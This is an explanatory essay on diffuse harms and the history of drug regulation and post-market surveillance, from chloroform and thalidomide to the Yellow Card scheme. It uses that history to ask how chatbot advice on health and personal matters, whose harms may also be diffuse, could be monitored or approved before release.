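# Drug Regulation, Diffuse Harms and the Case of AI Advice

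## What a diffuse harm is, and what counts as AI advice

A diffuse harm affects scattered people in a large population, mostly by raising the rate of something that already happens often, such as heart attacks, depression or debt. Because the outcome is common anyway, nobody can confidently trace a single case to the cause. The harm can be detected only by comparing how often the outcome occurs among people who use a product with how often it would have occurred had they not used it.

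Drug regulators have dealt with diffuse harms for decades. In most countries they require evidence from a drug's maker before the drug goes on sale, and they keep looking for harms afterwards because some don't show in that evidence. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language, now advise hundreds of millions of people on their health, money and private lives. If some of that advice is bad, the harms could well be diffuse. For example, a few more people might wait too long to see a doctor, among the many who already do. Whether this is happening is uncertain. One proposed remedy is to approve AI advice before release, as regulators approve drugs, but this depends on a similarity between the two products that may or may not hold. What does the history of drug regulation show about governing a product whose harms may be diffuse?

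### A strange defect and a common disease

Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, left babies without limbs. Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist at Leiden, writes in a commentary for the James Lind Library that doctors caught the effect because the defect was visually striking and "almost unheard of". A doctor who has never seen such a baby, then sees several whose mothers all took the same pills, already has most of the evidence, because almost nothing else could explain each case.

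Heart attacks are different. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 patients of a certain age have one each year, and that a new painkiller raises this to 7. (Rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, did roughly this sort of harm.) A cardiologist who treats one of the 7 finds a blocked artery in a patient of late middle age, perhaps a smoker, and no sign that the drug was involved. Five of the 7 would have had a heart attack without it. To suspect the painkiller, the cardiologist would need to know the rate of heart attacks among people who take it and among similar people who do not, which examining one patient cannot show.

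### A 2% rise among 100 million people

Some illustrative figures make the difficulty precise. Suppose that 100 million people use a product for a year, and that 14 in every 100,000 people die of a certain cause each year whether or not they use it.

The 14 per 100,000 is the background rate: how often an outcome occurs in a population without the product. The 100 million is the exposure, meaning the number of people who use the product (or, in other cases, the amount of use). Multiplying the two gives the deaths to expect if the product does nothing:

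100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000

If the product raises the risk by 2%, the relative risk, which is the rate among users divided by the rate they would have had without the product, is 1.02. The year's total is then 14,280 deaths, and the additional 280 are the excess cases.

Nobody can tell which 280 deaths the product caused. If the product only ever adds deaths, the chance that it caused any given death is 280 / 14,280, or just under 2%. In general the chance is (relative risk − 1) / relative risk, which is more than one half only when the relative risk is above 2. A coroner who examined each death separately and always concluded that the product didn't cause it would be right about 98% of the time, but would miss all 280 deaths that it did cause that year.

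The same number of excess cases would be easier to notice if the outcome were otherwise very rare. Suppose it were a defect with only 10 cases among these users in an ordinary year.

| | A common kind of death | An almost unheard-of defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the product | 14,000 | 10 |
| Excess cases | 280 | 280 |
| Total cases | 14,280 | 290 |
| Relative risk | 1.02 | 29 |
| Chance that the product caused a given case | about 2% | about 97% |

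The way to find the 280 deaths is to compare rates, but this is hard because nobody knows the background rate exactly. If somebody did, a surplus of 280 would stand out, since chance alone moves a count of 14,000 up or down by about 118 in a typical year (the square root of 14,000). The product has moved the rate from 14 to 14.28, and a hard winter, or a user base slightly older or poorer than the general population, could easily move it further. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the product, would make the two groups alike. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rise by the usual test of statistical significance, the trial would need more than a quarter of a billion people in each group for a year, several times the number of users the product has.

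The 280 is a net figure. A product that caused 1,000 deaths and prevented 720 would produce the same total, and would have caused about 7% of the year's deaths. This matters for anything that helps some users and harms others, as most medicines do and advice presumably does.

### Rare, delayed and small harms

Diffuse harms are different from rare ones. The 280 deaths are rare, at about one for every 357,000 users, but the defect in the table is exactly as rare and doctors would notice it quickly. A diffuse harm also doesn't have to be rare. The painkiller in the earlier example gives 2 in every 1,000 patients a heart attack each year, and each one is still hard to distinguish from heart attacks with other causes. In the definition, a "common" outcome is one that is common compared with the number of cases the product adds.

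A harm can also be diffuse without being delayed, though delay makes a diffuse harm harder to find, since people forget what they took and other causes pile up in the meantime. The James Lind Library commentary mentions diethylstilboestrol, a drug that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy. When a young woman developed a rare tumour of the vagina, her mother suggested that the drug, which the mother had taken two decades earlier, might be to blame. One family could make the connection after so long because the tumour was so unusual. A sleeping pill that leaves people slightly worse at driving the next morning does its harm within hours, but that harm is diffuse because the extra crashes look like all the other crashes.

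A small harm can be easy to notice. The antibiotic rifampicin turns urine orange, which is trivial, but almost everyone who takes it notices. In the worked example, the added risk to each user is tiny, but the harm to each of the 280 is as large as a harm can be. A user who knew the true figure might sensibly ignore that risk, while a government responsible for all 100 million users might not.

### Events, reactions and case reports

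Drug regulators use separate terms for what happened to a patient and what a drug caused. An adverse event is something bad that happens after a person uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that someone concludes, or at least suspects, the product caused. A case report describes one person's adverse event. A doctor may publish it in a journal, or anyone may send it to a regulator.

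In the worked example, all 14,280 deaths are adverse events. The product caused 280 of them, but nobody has grounds for classifying any particular death as an adverse reaction. If doctors reported every death to the regulator, 98% of the 14,280 reports would be about deaths the product did not cause. In practice, doctors would probably report very few, since an ordinary death gives them no reason to think of the product.

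In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had prescribed thalidomide freely, wrote to *The Lancet* about malformed babies born to women who had taken it. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, compared how often the defect occurred in babies whose mothers had used the drug with its expected frequency in the general population. McBride's case reports were enough to raise the alarm because the defect was so unusual, but a diffuse harm can be shown only by comparing rates, as Lenz did.

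People have begun to collect case reports about chatbots as well. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, lists accounts in medical journals and two public websites that gather stories of harm, and notes that their coverage is very uneven, in part because most people have never heard of the websites. (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI system behind a chatbot.) Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that databases built from news stories contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few "chronic, diffuse, and systemic ones". They add that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report a harm, how many people use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If recorded incidents and use both double in a year, the product may be no more dangerous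 than before. A count that stays near zero is also weak evidence of safety if nobody would think to report the harm.

### What counts as AI advice

From here on, "AI advice" means an answer from a general-purpose AI chatbot that a person may act on in a matter such as health, medicines, money, law or relationships. This includes an answer about whether two medicines are safe together or an opinion on whether to accept a job, but not a draft of a wedding speech. The term covers both good and bad advice.

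"General-purpose" excludes the AI devices that clinicians use, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A trained person interprets the output of those devices first, and the patient may not know that AI was involved. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them when AI is used. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash knows where the answer came from and can act on it without consulting a professional. The distinction depends partly on how a company presents its product. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder as of May 2026, and consumers had come to use general-purpose systems as health tools by default.

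The definition also leaves out chatbots that people use only for company, such as the invented personas on Character.AI and Replika. This use is less common than press coverage might suggest. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and The Next Web gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4%. The boundary is sometimes blurred. If a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening asks it one night whether to stop taking an antidepressant, the reply is AI advice.

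### How many people ask

Health is the best-measured subject. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults said they used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports an earlier poll that asked a different question. It found that one adult in four, or more than 66 million people, used AI for health, and more than half of these said they used it to supplement a doctor's care.

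About 47% of the health users surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. This is evidence that people find the answers useful, but not evidence about whether they cause diffuse harm. Users of the imaginary product above could report the same satisfaction while 280 more of them died each year.

Worldwide figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, three times the exposure in the worked example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million.

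The best figures on personal matters more broadly come from conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and cut them to about 639,000 to count each user once. People sought personal guidance in around 6% of these, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Of the conversations seeking guidance, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Claude's users may well differ from ChatGPT's, so these shares are at best a rough guide to what people ask chatbots in general.

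None of these numbers quite measures the exposure needed to calculate risk. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that, by the company's own account, a person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports another OpenAI estimate, that Americans sent over 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare in October 2026. That figure counts messages, and one person can send fifty in an evening. The most useful denominator would be the number of times people acted on what a chatbot told them. For a drug, prescriptions and sales give a fair approximation of the doses people swallow. There is no such record for AI advice, since a company that can count every message still does not learn what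 the reader did afterwards.

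## How drug law moved from case reports to approval before sale

Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has assessed evidence that the law requires the maker to supply. In most countries, this rule is less than a century old for drugs. A Victorian doctor who thought a medicine had killed a patient could describe the case in a journal, and other doctors could act on the report or ignore it.

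### The chloroform inquiries

James Young Simpson, an Edinburgh obstetrician, brought chloroform into general use as an anaesthetic in November 1847. Within eleven weeks it had killed Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old having an operation on an ingrowing toenail. Many later victims were also healthy people having minor operations, so there was little doubt that chloroform could kill, but doctors disagreed about how. John Snow, a London physician, held that a strong vapour could stop the heart before breathing stopped or at the same moment, and that doctors should measure the dose. Simpson and his Edinburgh colleagues held that breathing always failed first, so a doctor could pour chloroform freely onto a handkerchief as long as somebody watched the patient breathe.

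Stuart Anderson's *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored* (2016) traces the inquiries that followed. In 1864 a committee of a London medical society collected reports of 123 deaths and found, as Snow had, that chloroform could stop the heart. In 1880, after experiments on rabbits, a Glasgow committee reported that ether was better in almost every respect. Most doctors kept using the anaesthetic they were used to. The *British Medical Journal* reported 120 chloroform deaths between 1870 and 1880, and about 250 in the following decade. In 1889 Lawrie, a surgeon in Hyderabad who had trained in Edinburgh, ran a trial on 128 dogs and concluded that chloroform did not endanger the heart. *The Lancet* objected. Lawrie raised £1,000 for the journal to send its own expert, who experimented on 490 more animals and came to agree with Lawrie.

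*The Lancet* next turned to human patients. It sent a form to every doctor in the country, and a longer one to hospitals, asking how many times they had given anaesthetics in the previous ten years and how many patients had died under each. Without knowing how often each anaesthetic was used, nobody could tell whether chloroform was more dangerous than ether or only used more often. The 1893 report supported Snow. But deaths kept rising, from just over 40 a year in the early 1890s to more than 60 by the middle of the decade. The British Medical Association set up another committee in 1901, which took nine years to recommend a maximum strength of 2%. Chloroform eventually fell out of use as younger doctors replaced older ones.

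Philip Routledge, a clinical pharmacologist, wrote in 1998 that the 1893 survey had created the forerunner of a spontaneous reporting system, which collects case reports that clinicians choose to send in. Later histories have repeated this, often adding that the profession missed a chance to monitor other drugs in the same way. Anderson disagrees. The survey examined past deaths to settle one argument about anaesthetics, and nobody discussed continuing it or extending it to the other potent drugs then coming into use, such as phenacetin and cocaine. Anderson does not consider this a missed opportunity, because an opportunity has to be recognisable at the time.

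Anderson is convincing about what the commissioners intended. The figures are also a reason to doubt that a permanent reporting system would have achieved much on its own. Doctors had published counts of chloroform deaths for decades, and nobody had the authority to make them change their methods.

### The 1906 Act and its limits

The United States began by regulating drug labels. By the early 1900s journalists had exposed the contents of many "patent medicines", the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, and in 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act. Companies could still sell untested drugs, but they could not mislabel them, and they had to state on the label how much of certain substances a drug contained, including alcohol and several opiates.

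*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, describes how little the 1906 Act achieved in practice. Cavers was a law professor who helped draft the 1938 Act, and he admits to being a biased judge of it. Under the 1906 Act a drug was adulterated if its strength or purity fell below the standard its seller professed, so a poison that matched its own label was legal. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels didn't cover claims to cure disease. Congress responded in 1912 by banning cure claims that were both "false and fraudulent", so the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy did not break this law. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed for diabetics, won at trial. In another case, officials spent ten years and $75,000 getting claims about tuberculosis off the label of a medicine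 that was originally a horse liniment.

### Four years of reform, then the Elixir

In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, asked Walter Campbell, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether the law was adequate. Campbell said it was not, and Tugwell got President Roosevelt's permission to replace it. FDA officials and a few outside lawyers wrote a bill, which Senator Royal Copeland introduced that June. The FDA wasn't allowed to spend public money lobbying Congress, so it put on an exhibition of harmful and useless products that it could not remove from sale. A newspaper columnist called the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors".

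The bill then spent five years in Congress, mostly in committee, while drug makers, publishers and apple growers fought over its clauses. None of the early versions required approval before sale. They would have let the FDA seize a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed, but only once it was on the market. Cavers writes that a licensing system would have protected consumers far better if it had been feasible, but that Congress would not have accepted one. He also doubted that the science was ready for one.

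A medicine for sore throats changed this. Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that could cure streptococcal infections, came as a tablet or a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical. The finished product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was 72% diethylene glycol, 16% water and 10% sulfanilamide, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*. It also contained raspberry flavouring, sweetener and colouring.

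Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Carol Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an account in the FDA's own magazine, that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. A few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The company sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and issued warnings by newspaper and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician on October 14.

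Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. Some doctors had kept no addresses for their patients, and others hid the fact that they had prescribed the drug. One inspector found a bottle on a man's grave, where his family had placed his medicines according to custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. People had drunk the rest, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Paul Wax, 1995) puts the number who died at 105, many of them children.

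Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label was false. "Elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law and the FDA would have had no power to recover the bottles. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said he regretted the deaths but added, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

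### The 1938 Act: approval by default

Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, since the FDA would still have had to wait for deaths before acting. In the months after the disaster, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced separate bills to control new drugs. Congress added a version of Chapman's bill to the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938.

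The new clause, section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until they had an "effective" application.

1. The company filed an application with the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA. It had to contain full reports of the tests done to find out whether the drug was safe, along with its ingredients, the method of manufacture and the proposed label.
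2. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary intervened. The Secretary could postpone that date, up to 180 days after filing, to allow more time for study.
3. Before the application took effect, the Secretary could refuse it after offering the company a hearing. It was enough that the tests were inadequate or that they did "not show that such drug is safe".
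4. If later experience showed that the drug was unsafe, the Secretary could suspend the application and so stop further sales.

If an application left the regulator in doubt, the doubt counted against the company, which had to produce the evidence. Under the 1906 Act, by contrast, officials had to prove their case in court after the product was on sale. However, if the regulator did nothing for sixty days, the company could start selling, so the system depended on officials finding the faults in an application within that time. They received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, an average of about ten a week, according to the FDA's *Part III: Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

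The clause had two gaps. It did not apply to drugs already sold under the 1906 Act if their label claims stayed the same. It also let the Secretary exempt drugs supplied to qualified experts for research, and this exemption mattered a good deal when thalidomide arrived.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal obtained thalidomide in 1954 and began selling it as a sedative in 1957. Doctors prescribed it for anxiety, sleeplessness and morning sickness. In Britain, the Distillers Company sold it as Distaval. Neither country required companies to convince an independent body that a new drug was safe.

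Doctors reported nerve damage from thalidomide before they reported birth defects. At the end of 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a short letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years. According to Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno (2022), in *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the patients had tingling in the feet and later the hands, cold and pale toes, cramps at night and sometimes unsteadiness. Tingling feet have many causes, so this harm was much closer to a diffuse one than the birth defects were. Florence suspected the drug because the symptoms eased when patients stopped taking it. Doctors often rely on this sort of evidence, but it can't help identify the cause of a permanent injury or a single event such as a heart attack.

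Doctors could detect the birth defects without such a test. West German doctors reported no cases of phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs fail to develop, in the ten years to 1959, but they reported 477 in 1961 alone. McBride, the Australian obstetrician, found severe malformations in about one in five babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. If that proportion was right, there was a 99% chance that a group of only 20 such women would include at least one with an affected baby.

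In Germany, the nerve damage helped to reveal that thalidomide caused birth defects. According to the James Lind Library, the paediatrician Lenz began to suspect the drug because the mother of one malformed baby had had tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. Besides comparing rates, he worked out the stage of pregnancy at which the drug was most dangerous, and this timing made the link hard to dismiss as coincidence.

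Lenz spoke about thalidomide at a medical meeting on November 18, 1961. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the story on November 26, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. Historians disagree about whether Lenz's evidence or the publicity was decisive in the company's decision. Distillers withdrew the drug in Britain within days. Spanish officials did not ban it until May 1962. They then denied for more than thirty years that it had been sold in Spain, and they kept no register of victims, so estimates of the number of babies harmed there range from 1,500 to 3,000. Anderson puts the worldwide total at about 10,000.

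The James Lind Library commentary says that both doctors warned the company and that it "took years" to give in. That cannot be right about Lenz's evidence on birth defects, since the drug was withdrawn only nine days after the meeting. It is fairer about the nerve damage, because German doctors had been complaining to Grünenthal about this since 1959 and the company went on promoting the drug as harmless. In January 1962 the managing director of Distillers wrote to *The Lancet* that the shortage of data and official statistics made it particularly difficult to establish that thalidomide was harmful. The same issue carried Lenz's report of 52 malformed children whose mothers had taken it. Statistics were indeed scarce, but the defect was so rare that good ones weren't needed to establish the harm.

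### What Frances Kelsey did

An American company, William S. Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA, had sixty days to review the application. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, so the sixty days started again when the company sent more material. She did this several times, despite heavy pressure from Merrell. Early in 1961 she read Florence's letter and asked the company about nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, reasoning that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves might also injure a fetus. Merrell had none, and withdrew the application in March 1962, after the news from Germany.

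Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. She did not discover that the drug caused birth defects, and the known harm that worried her was mostly tingling in the hands and feet.

The FDA found 17 cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide in the United States, as it reports in *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, so Coca and colleagues aren't quite right that no patients there were affected. Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors under the research exemption, and some of the doctors kept no record of which patients received them.

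### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, largely about high prices and misleading advertisements. His bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when the American press learned of Kelsey's part in the thalidomide affair. That October, Congress unanimously passed an altered version that left out his price controls.

The most basic change was that after 1962 an official had to approve a company's application before the company could sell a new drug. The 1938 law had barred the sale of a new drug unless "an application" was effective, and a company could sell if its application sat unread for sixty days. Today's text, in the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, bars the sale unless "an approval of an application" is effective.

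*Public Law 87-781* (1962) also required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA later explained the change by saying that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". This makes sense when patients are choosing between treatments. Banbar was harmless in itself, but it would have killed any diabetic who took it in place of insulin. Other provisions tightened the rules for experimental drugs and required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA after a drug was on sale.

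| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must supply before selling a new drug | Nothing | Tests of safety | Tests of safety and proof of effectiveness |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing | Sale is legal | Sale becomes legal after 60 days | Sale stays illegal |
| Main grounds for removing a drug | A false label, or strength or purity below the professed standard | Also evidence that the drug is unsafe | Also a lack of evidence that it works |

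That left the thousands of drugs that companies had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Congress treated their applications as approved and gave the makers two years before the FDA could remove a drug solely because nobody had shown that it worked. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess these drugs, and panels of experts reviewed the claims for each one. Some older products were exempt, but only if they had never needed an application. In a case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973, one company claimed this exemption for drugs containing a substance from citrus fruit. It had submitted no controlled studies, and the FDA had withdrawn its approvals. The FDA reports that companies have since removed or relabelled thousands of prescription products. Most of these drugs had not injured anyone in a way that doctors would notice. The harm was that patients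 stayed ill because they took something useless. Such harm is very diffuse, and the reviewers dealt with it by asking for evidence of benefit.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain had come close to creating a drug regulator half a century earlier. The British Medical Association had analysed popular remedies and published the results in two books, *Secret Remedies* and *More Secret Remedies*, which showed how little the ingredients cost. Parliament appointed a committee, which asked 42 witnesses a total of 14,000 questions. It recommended a register of manufacturers, full disclosure of ingredients to a government department, and a commission with the power to prohibit a product. On August 4, 1914, the day Britain declared war on Germany, the House of Commons ordered the report to be printed, and nobody took up its main proposals.

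After thalidomide, Kenneth Robinson, a future minister of health, told the Commons that "the House and the public suddenly woke up" to how little protection there was. The British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. It had no legal powers at first and relied on manufacturers' agreement not to market a drug without its clearance. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told its member states to require authorisation before sale. West Germany, where thalidomide originated, passed a law requiring full licensing with proof of efficacy only in 1976.

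Ronald Mann, a physician who wrote about the history of medicines, suggested that the thalidomide children were in a sense late victims of the First World War, because it had ended the 1914 proposals. Anderson calls this fanciful and argues that a British regulator would probably have allowed thalidomide. Chemists had shown in 1874 that chloroform passes from a mother to her fetus, but medical students in the mid-twentieth century still learned that the placenta kept out almost everything. Reliable tests for birth defects did not exist, and animals were a poor guide to effects in humans. By 1976 scientists had tested more than 2,000 chemicals and found that about a third caused malformations in at least one species, while very few drugs were known to do so in humans.

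This is a good argument that a regulator wouldn't have found the defect, but a weaker one that a regulator wouldn't have stopped the drug. Kelsey didn't find the defect either. She asked for better evidence and refused to allow sales without it, and in the meantime doctors in other countries discovered what thalidomide did. A British official with the same power and stubbornness might have achieved as much, but only if another country had allowed sales first. If every country had waited, doctors would have discovered the harm through the first women to take the drug in early pregnancy, presumably after far fewer had taken it.

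### How companies test a drug in people

A company that wants approval for a drug today must first test it in the laboratory and in animals, then ask the FDA for permission to give it to people. The company then runs trials in three phases, each larger than the last, before it applies for approval (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*).

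Phase I usually involves fewer than a hundred people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose gradually, measure how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and watch for immediate ill effects. In Phase II they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease to find a suitable dose and look for signs of benefit. Phase III is the main test of whether the drug works. It is usually a randomised trial that compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically with several hundred to a few thousand people.

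Such trials are good at detecting benefits and common side effects. If animal tests missed the danger of a drug as poisonous as the Elixir, Phase I would reveal it. When 3,000 people take a drug, researchers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one user in 1,000, but only about a 26% chance for a reaction that affects one in 10,000.

A trial can miss a diffuse harm even when it is far more frequent than that. The imaginary painkiller raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 5 to 7 in every 1,000 patients. In a one-year trial with 3,000 people in each group, that would mean about 15 heart attacks among those taking the placebo and 21 among those taking the painkiller. Chance alone would produce a gap of six or more, in either direction, about a third of the time. The trial would record every heart attack, but nobody could reasonably conclude from it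 that the drug was dangerous. If ten million people then took the drug for a year, it would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

Trials also miss harms for other reasons. They usually exclude pregnant women, so a modern trial programme might not have detected thalidomide's effect on babies unless animal tests had pointed to it. They also tend to be short and to leave out people who are very old or take several other medicines.

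### Did disasters produce the laws?

In the usual account of this history, people died, the public was outraged, and legislators acted. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, heads its summary "History of the FDA as a History of Public Scandals". *The Lancet* printed McBride's letter on December 16, 1961, about two weeks after thalidomide had left the British market, but *Telling stories about medicines safety*, an article in a British medical bulletin, celebrates "the major impact that one short letter had on drug safety".

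The account fits 1938 best. Tugwell, Campbell and their allies had already done most of the work on a new law, and Cavers believed that some sort of law would pass. But their bills had no approval clause, and Congress added one because of the Elixir. The clause also closely matched the disaster, since any honest safety test would have kept the product off the market.

The 1962 changes to the law were a poor fit for the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative that would probably have passed a test of efficacy, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the existing law. The efficacy rule grew out of Kefauver's complaint that Americans were paying too much for drugs that often did little, and he got the votes for it because of thalidomide. Some of the other changes were relevant to what had gone wrong, especially the stricter control of experimental drugs and the end of the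 sixty-day default. More thorough testing in pregnant animals, which regulators adopted in the years that followed, best addressed the problem itself.

Drug laws did not always depend on disasters. The 1906 Act followed a long campaign by chemists and journalists, and no single mass poisoning prompted it. Chloroform killed patients on the operating table, in front of witnesses, for more than sixty years, and Britain responded with a series of committees rather than a law, perhaps partly because the deaths came one at a time in different hospitals, from a drug that spared many people agony. The doctors who gave the chloroform could also blame one another's technique.

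A sudden and obvious injury was therefore not enough to produce a law, but it seems to have helped a great deal. When Campbell argued for reform after the Elixir, he reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that had been causing deaths and blindness for years and still was, and cinchophen, a painkiller that destroyed the liver. The harm from these drugs had not been enough to get the bill through Congress, but it was at least unusual enough for doctors to connect it with a drug. If another medicine in the 1930s had been causing a few extra heart attacks, which were already common, Campbell would have had no reason to mention it.

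## How a drug's harms are found after it is on sale

Regulators use post-market surveillance to find harms that trials missed. For most of its history, it has depended on doctors to notice and report possible harms. More recently, researchers have begun to search the medical records of whole populations. The painkiller rofecoxib is the best case for comparing the two approaches, because several teams have reanalysed the old data to see how early each would have revealed the drug's harm.

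### What a trial with no cases can rule out

A trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one user in 1,000. So if none of the 3,000 develops liver failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

The general version is the rule of three. If none of n people has the event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At a true rate of p, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, a company would need to test the drug on 30,000 people and find no cases. If none of 3,000 people in trials develops liver failure and five million people then take the drug, as many as 5,000 of them could develop it without contradicting the trial results.

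The rule covers only events that hardly ever happen without the drug. To detect an increase in a common outcome, a trial must be far larger. A one-year trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the imaginary painkiller's two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients.

### Yellow Cards, Uppsala and the FDA

Britain set up its spontaneous reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Doctors who suspected an adverse reaction filled in a card from the back of their prescribing handbook and sent it to the regulator. The scheme received more than 750,000 reports in its first fifty years, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, published by Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, writes in *The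 value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that the scheme now receives around 60,000 in an average year. Patients have been able to report since 2005. Reporting is voluntary for patients and clinicians, but the MHRA notes that companies must by law pass on reports of serious reactions to their drugs.

A single country may have too few cases of a rare reaction for anyone to notice a pattern. In 1968 ten countries began to pool their reports through the World Health Organization (WHO) to prevent another disaster like thalidomide, and a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run the programme since 1978. *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System* (Lindquist, 2008) reports that the database held more than 3.8 million case reports by March 2007, when over 80 countries took part. Between 2000 and 2005 New Zealand sent 718 reports a year for every million inhabitants, the United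 States 538, Britain 320 and Spain 163. New Zealand's rate was more than four times Spain's, presumably because New Zealanders were more willing to report reactions and not because medicines there were that much more dangerous.

On March 11, 2026, the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a database that replaces seven older ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA says the older databases received about 6 million reports a year on products including vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. It also says the public can now see reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

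Publishing reports faster doesn't make them more informative. The WHO database accepts a report that gives only a country, a case number, a drug and a reaction, and Lindquist notes that few reports include even the key details. No reporting system counts the people who took the drug and stayed well.

### Reports that nobody sends

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions among patients, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors did somewhat better at reporting specific serious reactions to particular drugs, but the median share unreported was still 85%.

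Even an unmistakable reaction often goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. According to that review, Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of about 4% of them, or roughly 27. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review which found that failure to report was strongly related to clinicians' knowledge and attitudes.

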